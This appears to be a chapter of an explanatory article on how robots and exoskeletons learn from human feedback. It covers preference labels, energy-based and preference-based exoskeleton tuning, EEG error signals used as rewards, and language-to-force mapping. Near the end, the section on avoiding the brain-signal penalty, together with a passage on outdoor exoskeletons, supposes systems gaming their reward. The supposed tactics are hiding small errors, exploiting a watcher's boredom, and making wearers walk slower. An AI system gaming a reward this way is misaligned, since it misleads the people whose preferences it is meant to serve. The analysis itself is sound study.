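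Comparing attempts may also help people discover which qualities to name. Annotators first looked at whether the robot made each fold in a pair of shorts. As it improved, they turned their attention to wrinkles and the final alignment. It is unclear how freely they did so, because Torne and colleagues attribute the change to annotators writing their own criteria, but say elsewhere that the researchers set the qualities for this task in advance, as they did for the table and the cube.

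Even with good scores, someone has to decide how much speed to give up for care. Annotators make that decision when they give an overall preference, but with named qualities, it's made by whoever types the target scores into the prompt. Torne and colleagues say that choosing suitable values automatically is still an open problem. Asking for the highest score on every quality won't remove the tradeoff, since the fastest way to lay a table is unlikely to be the gentlest.

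### Later models from Physical Intelligence

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence released a general model that no longer needs separate training for each task. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on a wide mixture of data, including failures and the attempts that π\*0.6 had made during its own training. To keep the model from averaging good and bad behaviour, they added labels to the prompt:

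- how long the attempt took, to the nearest 500 steps
- its overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5
- whether the robot was making a mistake at that point

People assigned the quality scores and marked the mistakes. When the robot works, the prompt always specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15% of the recorded attempts at the task reached.

In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence reports that its own model, π0.7, succeeded as often as the specialised versions of π\*0.6 at espresso, laundry and boxes, and sometimes had a higher throughput. Ai and colleagues found that the model did worse without the labels. They also trained eight models on folding data, four with the labels and four without. As they added lower-quality data, the models with labels kept improving, while those without could get worse.

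So speed and quality are now separate instructions, and a user could presumably ask for slow, high-quality work. Under RECAP's reward, faster was always better. But quality is still a single number, which has the same problem as an overall preference. A fold that is neat but rough on the fabric and one that is gentle but crooked might both get a 3, and the user can't use the prompt to ask for one rather than the other.

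Ai and colleagues recognise that some details, such as the look of a neatly folded T-shirt, are "hard to express with language alone", so they show the model pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which another network can generate. This is a sensible way to convey where the sleeves should go, but a picture of the tamper resting on the coffee doesn't show how hard to press. The model's other inputs are still camera images and joint positions, now with a short history of both.

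Physical Intelligence has also kept working on speed, and in March 2026 it announced a method for improving throughput on precise tasks with a few hours of data. In October it opened a test version of its latest models to outside developers, who can upload their own data and fine-tune the models on their own robots. A café could fine-tune a model on recordings of its favourite barista. If the models take the same inputs as π0.7, the robot would learn where her hands went as she tamped the coffee, but would have to infer how hard she pressed.

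## Tuning a walking exoskeleton: energy use against felt preference

The annotators who compared toast videos could only watch the robot, but someone wearing a powered ankle exoskeleton feels every push. The device straps to the lower leg and shoe, and its motor helps the calf muscles press the foot down at the end of each step. It has to push at the right moment and with the right torque, or turning force. A one-kilogram weight hanging from the end of a horizontal metre-long rod produces a torque of about 10 newton-metres. Engineers give the moment as a percentage of the stride, which is the time between one landing of a heel and the next landing of the same heel. In a 1.1-second stride, 1% is 11 milliseconds.

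Wearers cannot state the right torque and timing in advance. They cannot demonstrate them either, because a recording of someone walking unaided shows muscle activity but not what help the person would prefer.

### Searching for the setting that saves the most energy

Juanjuan Zhang and colleagues popularised one solution in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2017). In human-in-the-loop optimisation, a device tries settings on a person, measures the body's response and uses it to choose the next settings. Zhang's team described each push with four numbers: the peak torque, the timing of the peak, the rise time and the fall time. The reward was low energy use, which they estimated from the oxygen the wearer breathed in and the carbon dioxide they breathed out.

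Breathing takes several minutes to catch up with a change in effort. To avoid waiting, the researchers fitted a curve to the first two minutes of breaths:

E(t) = E_final + (E_start − E_final) · exp(−t/τ)

E_final is the level at which energy use will settle, and τ sets how fast it gets there. If τ is 40 seconds, the change is 95% complete after two minutes, and the curve supplies the rest. The error of such an estimate is about 2%, according to Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022), in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*

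The search algorithm, called CMA-ES, drew eight settings at random from around its current best estimate. It ranked them by energy use, moved the estimate towards the best ones and drew another eight. Four rounds took about an hour of walking per person. With an exoskeleton on one ankle, the optimised settings cut energy use by an average of 24% in 11 people, compared with wearing the same device while it applied no torque. Zhang's team noted that some of this saving may have come from finding a pattern that suits people in general, and from giving wearers time to learn to use the device, rather than from tailoring the push to each person.

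### From an hour of breathing to a simulated walker

Later researchers tried to do without the breathing mask and the treadmill. *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* (Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for optimising an ankle exoskeleton outdoors using wearable sensors. The method worked as well as laboratory methods and found the best settings four times faster. Zhang is still developing the approach and co-wrote *A Gait-Conditioned Human-in-the-Loop Optimization Framework* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

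A more radical change is to replace the person with a simulation. *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) describes a line of work in which researchers train one controller in simulation and give it to everyone, with no experiments on individual users. In a follow-up, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control*, trained a hip exoskeleton alongside a simulated body driven by 304 muscle elements. The body learned to walk first, and then body and device learned together. The main part of the device's reward was

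r = max(1 − E/150, −5)

where E is the power in watts that the simulated hip muscles consume. Cutting E from 150 watts to 120 raises this reward from 0 to 0.2. Smaller terms penalised large or jerky commands and gave the device a small share of the simulated walker's own reward.

Eight healthy adults then walked with the device without any individual tuning. All of them used less energy than when they wore it unpowered, by 18.3% on average. Walking without the device is the fairer baseline, since its weight and fit alone raised energy use by 13.1%. Against that baseline, the powered device reduced energy use by 7.4% on average, though two of the eight people used more.

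Yuan and colleagues also trained a version with an extra reward for the motor's mechanical power, which was positive when the motor pushed the way the leg was already moving and negative when it resisted. In simulation, that version cut the body's energy use by only 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for the version without the extra reward. The comparison slightly favours the version without the reward, because it started from the other version's finished training and was then trained further. Still, a motor can do more work without saving its wearer much effort.

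Simulation makes the device much quicker to set up, but it removes the wearer's opinion from the process. The controller responds to how each person's hips move and doesn't account for whether they like the push.

### Tuning by feel

*The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022) describes a University of Michigan study in which 24 people tuned the exoskeletons they wore on both ankles. Half were new to the technology and half knew it well. As they walked on a treadmill, they adjusted the exoskeletons by touching points on a blank grid on a tablet. They weren't told that one direction changed the peak torque and the other changed its timing, so they had to find the settings they preferred by feel.

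Inexperienced users settled on a setting in about one minute and 45 seconds, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022). Preferred torques ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres and preferred timings from 54.1% to 60.3% of the stride. People could not have put these preferences into words, but their choices were fairly consistent when they repeated the search, with standard deviations of 1.7 newton-metres and 1.5 percentage points.

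The evidence that people prefer different settings is stronger for torque than for timing. If 24 people all wanted the same timing, random variation of 1.5 points would still spread their single choices over about six points, roughly the range Ingraham and colleagues found. The same calculation for torque gives a spread of less than 7 newton-metres, but they found a spread of 11.5. Height and weight, which experts often use to tune these devices, had no effect on the preferred settings.

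Preferences also changed with experience. First-time users wanted more torque as the experiment went on, and experienced users wanted much more than first-time users did. A single tuning session on the first day might therefore leave someone with a device that soon feels too weak. The energy-saving setting may also change as people learn to walk with an exoskeleton. In one experiment, practice kept reducing participants' energy use until they had walked for about 109 minutes over several days.

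### Whether people prefer what saves them energy

Wearers don't simply choose the setting that saves the most energy, so researchers still need a breathing mask to measure energy use. In *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, Young, Foss and colleagues (2017) measured both energy use and preference in the same ten people. Their hip exoskeleton could help swing the thigh forward (flexion) or drive it back (extension), with four timings for each. People walked for ten minutes with each of these eight settings and with the device unpowered. During each walk, they nodded or shook their heads to show whether they preferred the current setting to the previous one.

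The participants' preferences did not correlate with energy use (p = 0.752). Nine of the ten participants preferred help with flexion, although help with extension tended to save more energy. At the timing that worked best on average for each, extension help saved 8.4% and flexion help saved 6.1%, compared with the unpowered device. Participants did tend to prefer powered walking, which usually took less energy than unpowered walking.

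Young and colleagues conclude that asking users is a poor way to find the most efficient timing. That seems right for this device, but the test made comparison difficult. Wearers compared each setting only with the one that happened to come before it, in a walk that had started ten minutes earlier. With ten wearers, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship between preference and energy use.

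A newer experiment found more agreement between preference and energy use. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 11 people use a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton, with the peak torque fixed at 12 newton-metres. Tuning took 10.9 minutes on average. With their chosen settings, people used 16.6% less energy than when the device applied no torque, and an estimated 13.1% less than when walking without it. An earlier energy-based search for a hip device took about four times as long to set only two parameters, though it had no rule for stopping early.

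Schäfer and colleagues then shifted each timing by 4% and 8% of the stride in both directions, but none of these shifts significantly changed the energy saving. The researchers suggest that wearers may have taken comfort into account, or preferred settings where small errors do little harm. A simpler possibility is that energy use barely depends on timing in this range, in which case people could choose whatever felt best while using almost no extra energy.

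Schäfer's participants did not choose purely by feel, because the researchers had asked them to find a preferred setting that reduced walking effort, and a monitor showed them the shape of the push. On average, they preferred the switch from extension to flexion at 44.2% of the stride, later than the 38.7% and 32.6% found in two earlier studies that minimised energy use. However, those studies used different devices, and Schäfer's participants all started from a setting of 50%, which may have led them to choose a later switch.

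Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, also tuned by preference first and measured energy afterwards. Their five participants used 8.6% to 13.0% less energy with the device than without it on a treadmill, depending on speed, and 4.5% less on an outdoor route. So a device tuned by preference can save energy. None of these three experiments compared both ways of tuning the same device for the same people, so it remains unclear whether tuning by preference saves as much energy as tuning for energy.

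One reason to expect a difference is that people are bad at noticing how much energy they use. Medrano and colleagues had ten people wear ankle exoskeletons whose push changed every two minutes. After each change, a thumbs up or down showed whether walking felt like more exertion than before. The researchers fitted a curve for the probability of answering "more":

P = 0.02 + 0.96 / (1 + exp(−1.155 · x/J))

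Here x is the percentage change in energy use and J is the change that a person judges correctly 75% of the time. J averaged 22.7% but varied widely between people. The best devices save about 14% of energy compared with walking without a device. By this formula, an average person would judge a 14% change correctly about 66% of the time and a 5% change 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

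Elliott Rouse, who worked on both Michigan studies, argues in the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023) that the field relies too heavily on energy savings, which people can barely perceive. But a walker who can't detect a saving from one two-minute stretch to the next may still be less tired after a day in the hills. People also tend to adopt energy-saving ways of walking without knowing it, as Medrano and colleagues acknowledge, so their bodies may respond to savings they cannot report.

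### What a measurement of energy leaves out

Energy use is a useful reward because it is objective and hard to fake. A wearer who wants to please the researchers can overstate how good a setting feels, but cannot easily use less oxygen for an hour. Measuring energy use also doesn't require the wearer's opinion, which helps with people who have trouble judging or describing what they feel.

However, as with heart rate, the engineer has to assume how energy use relates to what the wearer wants. Engineers usually assume that less energy is better and nothing else matters, so the specification gap is everything else the wearer cares about. For example, a hypothetical exoskeleton that lowered energy use by making the calf muscles work less would get a higher reward even if it made its wearer feel unsteady on every step or rubbed their shin sore.

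Schäfer and colleagues measured one such drawback by asking people how far they felt in control of the exoskeleton's movements, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.80 with no torque and 0.49 with the settings people had chosen themselves. The same torque that saved energy made all but one person feel less in control. The participants were wearing an exoskeleton for the first time that day, so this loss of control might well fade, but a search based on breathing alone would not detect it.

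Some discomfort may affect the energy measurement indirectly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Walking Economy With an Ankle Exoskeleton Prior to Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, warn that uncomfortable patterns during the search can make its outcome inaccurate. A person who tenses up against an unpleasant push probably burns more energy, so the search would tend to avoid that setting. But sore skin that does not change how someone walks would not have this effect.

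The reward also depends on conditions that engineers can easily take for granted, such as the fixed walking speed on a treadmill. Outdoors, a device rewarded for lowering energy use per minute could succeed by making its wearer walk more slowly. That would be reward hacking, since the wearer wants to arrive with less effort and still be on time. Measuring energy per metre would remove much of the incentive, but it wouldn't settle how much effort an earlier arrival is worth. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues (2024) set out to optimise speed and energy economy together for older adults, because both tend to decline with age. Someone still has to decide how much each should count, as with the named qualities in the toast experiment.

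### Recognising the right setting

The touchscreen grid lets wearers communicate a preference without describing or demonstrating it. They adjust the settings until the push feels right, so they only need to recognise what they like.

This kind of feedback fits Jeon and colleagues' formula unusually well. The options are the points on the grid, and each point implies exactly one behaviour of the device. Repeating the search even gives an estimate of β, which designers often have to guess. If a wearer's reward falls with the square of the distance from their ideal torque, choices that vary by 1.7 newton-metres imply

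β = 1 / (2 × 1.7²) ≈ 0.17

Tuning by feel also avoids the error in the finger-pressing experiments, because the wearer only judges whether the push feels right and does not have to reproduce a force. If the push feels weaker than it is, this does no harm as long as it feels the same in everyday use. But it may come to feel weaker once the wearer has learned to predict it, which could be one reason experienced users want more torque, though nobody has tested this explanation.

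Users can adjust only the settings they have controls for. Schäfer's participants could not ask for a gentler push, because the torque was fixed. With more controls, users may miss good combinations of settings. The thumbstick let people adjust several timings before trying them out, but they changed only one at a time in 97.5% of cases, and some explored only part of the range. If a later peak feels good only when the torque also fades later, someone who tries each change separately will dislike both and never find the combination.

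When there are more parameters to tune, an algorithm can choose pairs of settings and ask the wearer which feels better. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used such comparisons because people find them easier and more reliable than giving numbers. Liu and colleagues tuned six parameters of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds, which took about 20 minutes per session. After each answer, their algorithm estimated how much the wearer would like untried settings, assuming that similar settings feel similar, and proposed two more. In later tests, the five participants chose the tuned push over a random one 90.7% of the time. Random pushes are a weak baseline, and participants chose the tuned push less reliably when the two were similar.

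Sometimes the honest answer is that two settings feel the same. Torne and colleagues discarded such answers, but Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, learn from them. If Δ is how much better A is than B for the wearer, on a scale where the model's typical variation is 1, then

P(prefers A) = Φ((Δ − 0.15) / 0.20)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same expression with −Δ gives the probability of preferring B, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. For two equally good settings, the model predicts a tie 55% of the time, so a tie is evidence that the settings are close. When A is better by 0.35, the wearer should choose it 84% of the time.

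The right push also changes with walking speed, and Baek and colleagues used this model to address that problem. In data from nine healthy adults wearing ankle or elbow exoskeletons, a person's preferences tended to be more alike at similar speeds or loads. Sharing answers between those conditions improved the model's estimates when each person had tried only five settings per condition. For the ankle, the correlation with preferences estimated from all the data rose from 0.64 to 0.72. A wearer might therefore need to give only a few answers at each of several speeds, but the researchers used recorded answers and have not yet tuned a device this way while someone is wearing it.

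## Brain signals as a reward for a robot arm

For each new exoskeleton setting, the wearer had to breathe into a mask for minutes or answer another question. Someone watching a robot arm might give feedback faster and with less effort through brain activity. When people notice that something has gone wrong, the voltage on their scalp changes within a fraction of a second, even if they say nothing. Researchers call this change an error-related potential and record it with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures tiny voltages through electrodes in a cap.

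According to Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, the voltage over the front and centre of the head typically dips about 80 milliseconds after a person makes a mistake in a choice task. A larger rise follows, between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the mistake. People produce this response unintentionally, and they also produce it when a robot makes the mistake.

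The brain response identifies a particular moment, but as with heart rate and energy use, an engineer has to assume how it relates to what the person wants.

### From a voltage to a reward

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a fairly typical series of steps. Software filters the EEG and cuts out the two seconds around each robot action. A small neural network, the decoder, has learned from labelled examples to tell responses to errors from other responses. It outputs p, the probability that the person saw an error. The reward is then

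reward = task reward + w × (1 − p)

where w is the weight on the brain signal. If p is 0.8 for one movement and 0.1 for another, the second earns 0.7 × w more. The arm then trains on this total by reinforcement learning.

A later version, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), replaced 1 − p with 0.5 − p, so that the decoder adds nothing to the reward when p is 0.5. Under both formulas, an arm can earn reward without making progress, as long as it does nothing objectionable.

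### Simulated arms and recorded brains

The first of these experiments used a simulated arm that had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people, none of whom had watched the arm. Ehrlich and Cheng (2018) had recorded it for *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, in which people pressed an arrow key to indicate a target on a screen and a small humanoid robot turned its head either towards the target or the wrong way.

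Kim, Shin and Lee trained a decoder for each person on the other 11 people's recordings. Most decoders were right 70% to 90% of the time, though a few were barely better than chance. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain reward. With only a reward for completing the task and a penalty for collisions, it never succeeded. With a hand-designed reward that also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path, it succeeded in 54%. They compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 worked best. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), reports the same experiment and results, so it is not a replication.

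Kim, Shin and Jang used the same brain recordings with a simulated seven-jointed arm and tried five weights. They do not report how accurate the decoders were.

| Weight on the brain reward | Success | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

Giving the brain signal a moderate weight seems to have helped, but the arm did worse with the heaviest weight than with no brain signal. Results varied so much, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points for success, that the differences between neighbouring weights mean little. The researchers conclude that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but the arm collided more often at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 than without the brain signal.

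A more basic problem with both experiments is that the people recorded in Munich were reacting to a robot turning its head, sometimes the wrong way, and not to a simulated arm passing a cereal box. Neither study explains how the researchers matched the recordings to the arm's movements. If they played the recordings in order, the brain reward was unrelated to what the arm did. More likely, a rule in the simulation determined when the arm had made an error, and the software then supplied a recording of someone seeing an error. In that case, the brain data only added realistic noise to the rule's output.

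The experiments can still show whether an arm can learn from a reward that noisy, but they can't show that it learned what people like. Kim, Shin and Lee suggest that their arm took less direct paths than the one with the hand-designed reward because it was following people's implicit preferences, but nobody had expressed a preference about those paths.

With a live watcher, the decoder would also have to work on a new task. Ehrlich and Cheng tested this on a small scale by replacing the robot's head with a cursor that moved towards or away from the target. Decoders trained and tested on the robot recordings caught 66% of the robot's errors, but decoders trained on the cursor recordings caught 35%. The researchers advise against reusing a decoder on another task without recalibrating it, even when the tasks are as similar as these.

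### What a noisy decoder does to a reward

Suppose a decoder is right 75% of the time, both when the robot has made an error and when it hasn't, and the robot errs in 10% of moments. In 1,000 moments there are 100 errors, and the decoder flags 75 of them. It also wrongly flags a quarter of the other 900 moments, or 225. Only 75 of its 300 flags, or 25%, therefore mark real errors. The 25 errors it misses earn the same reward as good behaviour.

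So many false flags would make the signal useless for some purposes. A robot that stopped at every flag would make 225 unnecessary stops. If the robot improved until it erred in only 1% of moments, about 97% of the flags would be false.

A reward can tolerate more noise because training averages over many attempts. If a flagged action earns −0.5 and an unflagged one earns +0.5, then for a decoder with accuracy a,

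average reward of a good action − average reward of an error = 2a − 1

With a perfect decoder, the average reward is 1 higher for good actions than for bad ones. At 75% accuracy, it is still 0.5 higher. If the person watches the same action nine times and the decoder's mistakes are independent, a majority of the nine readings will be right about 95% of the time.

The mistakes may not be independent, however. If a decoder tends to flag fast movements that the person doesn't object to, more examples will only strengthen the robot's mistaken estimate that it should slow down. The same problem arises with people who consistently press too hard.

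Repetition also takes the watcher's time. Kim, Shin and Lee's arm trained for 150,000 steps, and a separate two-second recording for each step would take about 83 hours. Overlapping the recordings would save time but make it harder to tell which step caused a response. In experiments covered by Achanccaray and colleagues' review, boredom and a demanding second task both weakened the error response, so the signal would probably get worse as the hours passed.

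Both 2025 studies found that even people with weak decoders provided a useful reward. Experiments with live signals suggest that decoder accuracy matters more than those findings imply. In two experiments covered by Achanccaray and colleagues, how well a robot learned correlated strongly with how well the decoder worked (0.87 to 0.97).

### Real arms and live signals

In the first of that line of experiments, a real arm learned what people's hand gestures meant from EEG alone. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) had seven people choose their own gestures to send the arm left, right or forward. If the arm went the wrong way, the person's error response was supposed to give it a reward of 0 instead of 1. To guard against missed errors, the software checked each response in two overlapping time windows and gave a reward of 1 only if it found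 no error in either.

The decoder's average accuracy, giving equal weight to errors and correct actions, was 90%, and ranged from 73% to 98% between people. The arm chose correctly in 92% of its 60 actions, partly because the researchers had first trained it on another person's gestures with perfect feedback. It also had only three actions to choose from, each plainly right or wrong. The experiment shows that brain signals can teach a robot which task to do, but people could easily have told it that in words.

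How far an arm should stay from a wine glass is closer to the kind of preference people find hard to specify. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021), eight people watched a real arm move across a table, past a glass. They held a joystick and released it if the arm seemed about to pass too close to the glass. Each person first watched about 400 passes so that the researchers could train a decoder on their brain activity around the moment of release.

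The arm then learned by inverse reinforcement learning. The software weighted each path by 1 − p, so paths that provoked an error response counted for less. It inferred from the weighted paths how much reward to give each distance from the glass, then planned a new path. Three to five paths were enough to start with.

At first, with the arm's avoidance settings chosen at random, people corrected 60 of 224 passes, or 27%. Once the arm was learning, they corrected 9 of 336, or 3%. With five other people and a more complicated task of moving objects around a table, corrections fell from 21% to 8%. The decoder was right only 70% of the time when monitoring the arm continuously, but the method still worked because it combined several paths. People whose responses were decoded less accurately had to correct the arm more often.

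The starting point was random, so any sensible distance would probably have produced some of this improvement. But the arm learned to pass closer to the glass for one participant than for another, and the settings it learned for each person were more like the ones they had accepted earlier than the ones they had corrected. This is good evidence that the signal carried some information about individual preferences.

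Releasing the joystick might have produced the brain activity, so Batzianoulis and colleagues also tested people who only watched while someone else held it, and their brain responses to bad paths were similar. This matters for people with paralysis, who may be unable to push an arm or hold a joystick. For people who can do either, a physical correction is much clearer than the brain signal. The joystick also made the arm swerve during some of the passes it learned from, so the learning did not depend on brain activity alone.

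### Surprise, comfort and pain

An error-related potential occurs when an action does not match what the person expected. If a care robot grips someone's wrist too hard every morning, she may be surprised only the first time, even though the grip still hurts after that. The response can also be strong when nothing bad has happened. In the workload experiment that Achanccaray and colleagues describe, the "error" was a robot arm stopping unexpectedly, and stopping is often the safest thing a robot can do.

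Surprise and dislike do sometimes coincide. In another experiment in their review, people preferred the most predictable of several ways of controlling an arm, which also provoked weaker error responses. Ehrlich and Cheng left open whether the signal would work for actions that are correct but badly timed, or for actions that different people would judge differently. The wine glass experiment partly answers the second question, but participants were reacting largely to a possible collision, so it does not show that the brain would respond in the same way to a movement that was safe but slightly unpleasant.

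When a robot touches someone, the person may feel an error without seeing it. *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors introduced by an active orthosis device* provides recordings from people wearing a powered brace. The recordings were made to test whether errors that people feel evoke the same brain responses as errors they see. Even a perfect decoder of felt errors might detect only that the brace had moved the wrong way, not which of two correct movements was more comfortable.

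The size of the response carries some information about how bad an error was. In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023) had 16 people steer a cursor with a joystick and occasionally rotated its direction of movement. With continuous decoding, the software caught 35% of 20-degree errors, 60% of 40-degree errors and 72% of 60-degree errors. On average, people began to suspect a rotation at about 8 degrees and were sure of it at about 12. The decoder's output rose until about 30 degrees and then levelled off. A reward based on this signal would therefore hardly distinguish a large error from a very large one, and would mostly miss small ones.

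### Slower signals from the body

Other signals might track discomfort for longer than a moment of surprise. Achanccaray and colleagues list heart activity, skin conductance (which rises with sweating), muscle activity, breathing and eye tracking among the measurements researchers use to assess stress and other mental states in people around robots. They also note that working close to a robot can cause fear, and that its speed and unpredictable movements can add to mental workload.

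If such a signal stayed high for as long as a grip hurt, it could reveal the problem even after the person had stopped being surprised by it. But the cause of the signal is hard to identify, because a heart may beat faster in response to the robot, a flight of stairs or a worrying phone call. Software that reads facial expressions has a similar weakness, and in one of the driving experiments described earlier, it failed to detect that passengers felt unsafe.

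Muscle activity can also carry deliberate commands. In a study of a drilling robot in the same review, when the system detected a brain response, it looked for a hand gesture from the supervisor, which it read from the electrical activity of the muscles. The combined system chose 97.3% of targets correctly, although the error decoder was right only about 54% of the time in tests on two people. The muscle signals showed which target the person wanted, but not whether the drilling made them uncomfortable.

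Timing is also a problem with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure changes in blood flow and oxygen in the brain. These changes take several seconds to develop. A robot that acts 50 times a second, like the espresso robot, performs 250 actions in five seconds, and any of them could have caused the change. However, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes using fNIRS to estimate how well a task is performed, whereas most work on error potentials only separates errors from everything else. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses the signal to adjust the reward, the estimated long-term value of an action and how much emphasis each recorded moment gets in training. The robot learns from a limited set of existing recordings, so nobody has to watch it during training, but it also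 gets no human reactions to the new behaviour it learns.

### How a robot could avoid the penalty

A person cannot easily fake an error response, but a robot could learn to avoid causing one without behaving any better. The easiest way would be to make errors too small to notice. In Iwane and colleagues' experiment, reducing an error from 60 degrees to 20 would cut the chance of detection from 72% to 35%. If a robot also earned reward for speed, it might earn the most by making many small errors, such as passing slightly too close to things or pressing slightly too hard. It might also make its worst errors where the watcher can't see them, much as a robot can exploit a camera's angle.

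A robot could also earn more reward by becoming predictable, without getting any better at the task. Suppose it puts plates down with a thump. At first the decoder gives each thump an error probability of 0.6, which earns −0.1 under the 0.5 − p formula. Once the owner expects the noise, the probability might fall to 0.2, and the same thump would earn 0.3. A gentler robot that still surprised her a little because it varied its movements might earn only 0.2. Ehrlich and Cheng varied how often their robot made errors because of the risk of habituation. Batzianoulis and colleagues found that people kept correcting the robot arm at about the same rate throughout the first 400 passes, but those passes were random, so there was no consistent fault to get used to.

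Another weakness is that the reward depends on the watcher's state. Boredom and mental workload reduce error responses, so a robot's reward could rise simply because the person had stopped paying attention. Training would then reinforce whatever the robot was doing at the time. With enough practice, the robot might learn that working slowly and monotonously leads to a higher reward.

None of the experiments described here tested for reward hacking of this kind, and most gave the robot little opportunity for it. The simulated arms could not bore or fool anyone, because their brain data came from old recordings. The gesture robot had only three actions, and the arm near the wine glass could adjust only how it avoided obstacles. The result closest to reward hacking came from the simulated arm with the heaviest weight on the brain reward, which had the fewest collisions but also the lowest success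 rate. Kim, Shin and Jang think it became overly cautious. A reward for avoiding errors could have that effect, because an arm that barely moves rarely makes one, but the collision counts vary too much to be sure.

A direct test would need a live watcher and a robot with much more freedom. After training, the researchers could measure the robot's forces and distances, ask the watcher how the robot had behaved, and show the same movements to people who were not used to it. If these people's brains responded to errors that the watcher's brain no longer responded to, the training would have changed the watcher's reactions as well as the robot's behavior.

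## Wipe a bit more firmly: telling a robot how to act

A brain signal can show a robot that it has done something wrong, while the words "not so hard" also show it what to change. Talking is quick, and people already correct each other this way. The wiping robot's owner may not be able to put her preference into exact words, but she can say "a bit more firmly" instead of "6 newtons". This helps only if such phrases describe the manner she wants well enough and the robot changes its movements in response.

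### How gentle is "gently"?

Tejwani, Velazquez and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication*, give the example of a physiotherapist who tells a patient, "I will lift your leg gently". The patient doesn't know how gentle that is until the therapist starts to lift.

The researchers asked ten people to hold the end of a robot arm and move it to match 42 phrases, such as "smoothly right", while a sensor recorded the force. The same people felt the arm make random movements, with forces between 0.5 and 15 newtons, and described each one using a short list of words. A neural network then learned to translate between phrases and forces.

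Tejwani and colleagues report that different people could use very different forces for the same phrase, such as "gently left". To keep these differences from interfering with the network's training, they rescaled the recordings. Suppose one person's pushes run from 1 newton for "softly" to 9 for "harshly", and another's run from 4 to 24. Rescaling each person's pushes to a range from 0 to 1 puts "softly" at 0 and "harshly" at 1 for both. The network can then learn that "softly" means less force than "harshly", but not how many newtons either person has in mind.

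### A line from gentle to firm

*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) gets the amount of force from demonstrations instead. The robot arranges the demonstrations on a line from gentle to firm, and a language model converts the user's words into a point on that line.

During training, a network called an encoder reduces each demonstration to a single number, z. The policy receives z along with what the robot senses, and learns by behaviour cloning to reproduce the demonstration. A gentle wipe and a firm one need different actions in the same situation, so z has to differ between them.

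So far, nothing stops the encoder from putting two similar wipes far apart. Training therefore also minimises a proportionality loss, which is the average over all pairs of demonstrations of

(|zᵢ − zⱼ| − k · dᵢⱼ)²

Here dᵢⱼ is the average distance between the robot's states at matching moments in demonstrations i and j, and k is a constant that training adjusts. Suppose k is 0.1 and dᵢⱼ is 10 between a gentle wipe and a firm one, 4 between the gentle wipe and a third, and 6 between the firm wipe and the third. If the gentle wipe is at 0 and the firm one at 1, the loss is zero when the third is at 0.4. At 0.7, the third would be 0.3 too far from the gentle wipe and 0.3 too close to the firm one, and the loss would be 0.06.

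These distances don't determine which end of the line is firm, so the researchers label one demonstration at each extreme. The language model, GPT-4o mini, receives the two labels, the current value of z and some rules. For "slightly more", it should move z by 10% to 20% of the range, and for "much more" by 30% to 40%. If z is 0.40 and the robot's owner says "a bit more firmly", the new value should be between 0.50 and 0.60. For "much more firmly", it should be between 0.70 and 0.80.

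Robledo and colleagues tested TacStyle on a simulated arm wiping a table, with 30 demonstrations at five heights, and on a real arm folding a T-shirt with a human partner, with 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness. Policies that received the words directly did about as well as TacStyle when every demonstration had a label, but much worse with labels for only the two extremes, which are all TacStyle needs. Removing the proportionality loss had little effect on wiping but made folding much less accurate.

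TacStyle's advantage was clearest for relative requests. When the researchers repeatedly asked for a slightly looser or tighter fold, the robot kept adjusting in the right direction. The policies that received the words directly soon settled on a similar tightness for both requests. Their language network had turned "more tightly" and "more loosely" into nearly the same numbers.

In these tests, a second copy of GPT-4o mini, which had a description of the task, wrote the requests and labels, and no users took part. One label was "wipe softly with a higher height for lighter contact", which few people cleaning a table would say. Robledo and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be more ambiguous, and that a single line cannot represent a request such as "wipe firmly but slowly".

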